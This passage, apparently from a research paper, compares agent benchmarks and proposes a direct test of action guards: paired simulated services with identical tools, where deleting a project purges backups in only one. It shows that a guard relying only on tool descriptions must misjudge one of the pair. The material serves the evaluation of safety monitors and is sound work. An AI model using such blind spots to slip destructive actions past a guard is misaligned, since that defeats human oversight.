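This benchmark and CascadeBench score language models' predictions. Neither tests a guard, and POLAR's evaluation measures completed tasks. A direct test of a guard could use pairs of simulated services that have identical tools but differ in whether deleting a project purges the backups. A guard that uses only the tool descriptions would give the same answer for both services, so it would be wrong about at least one.
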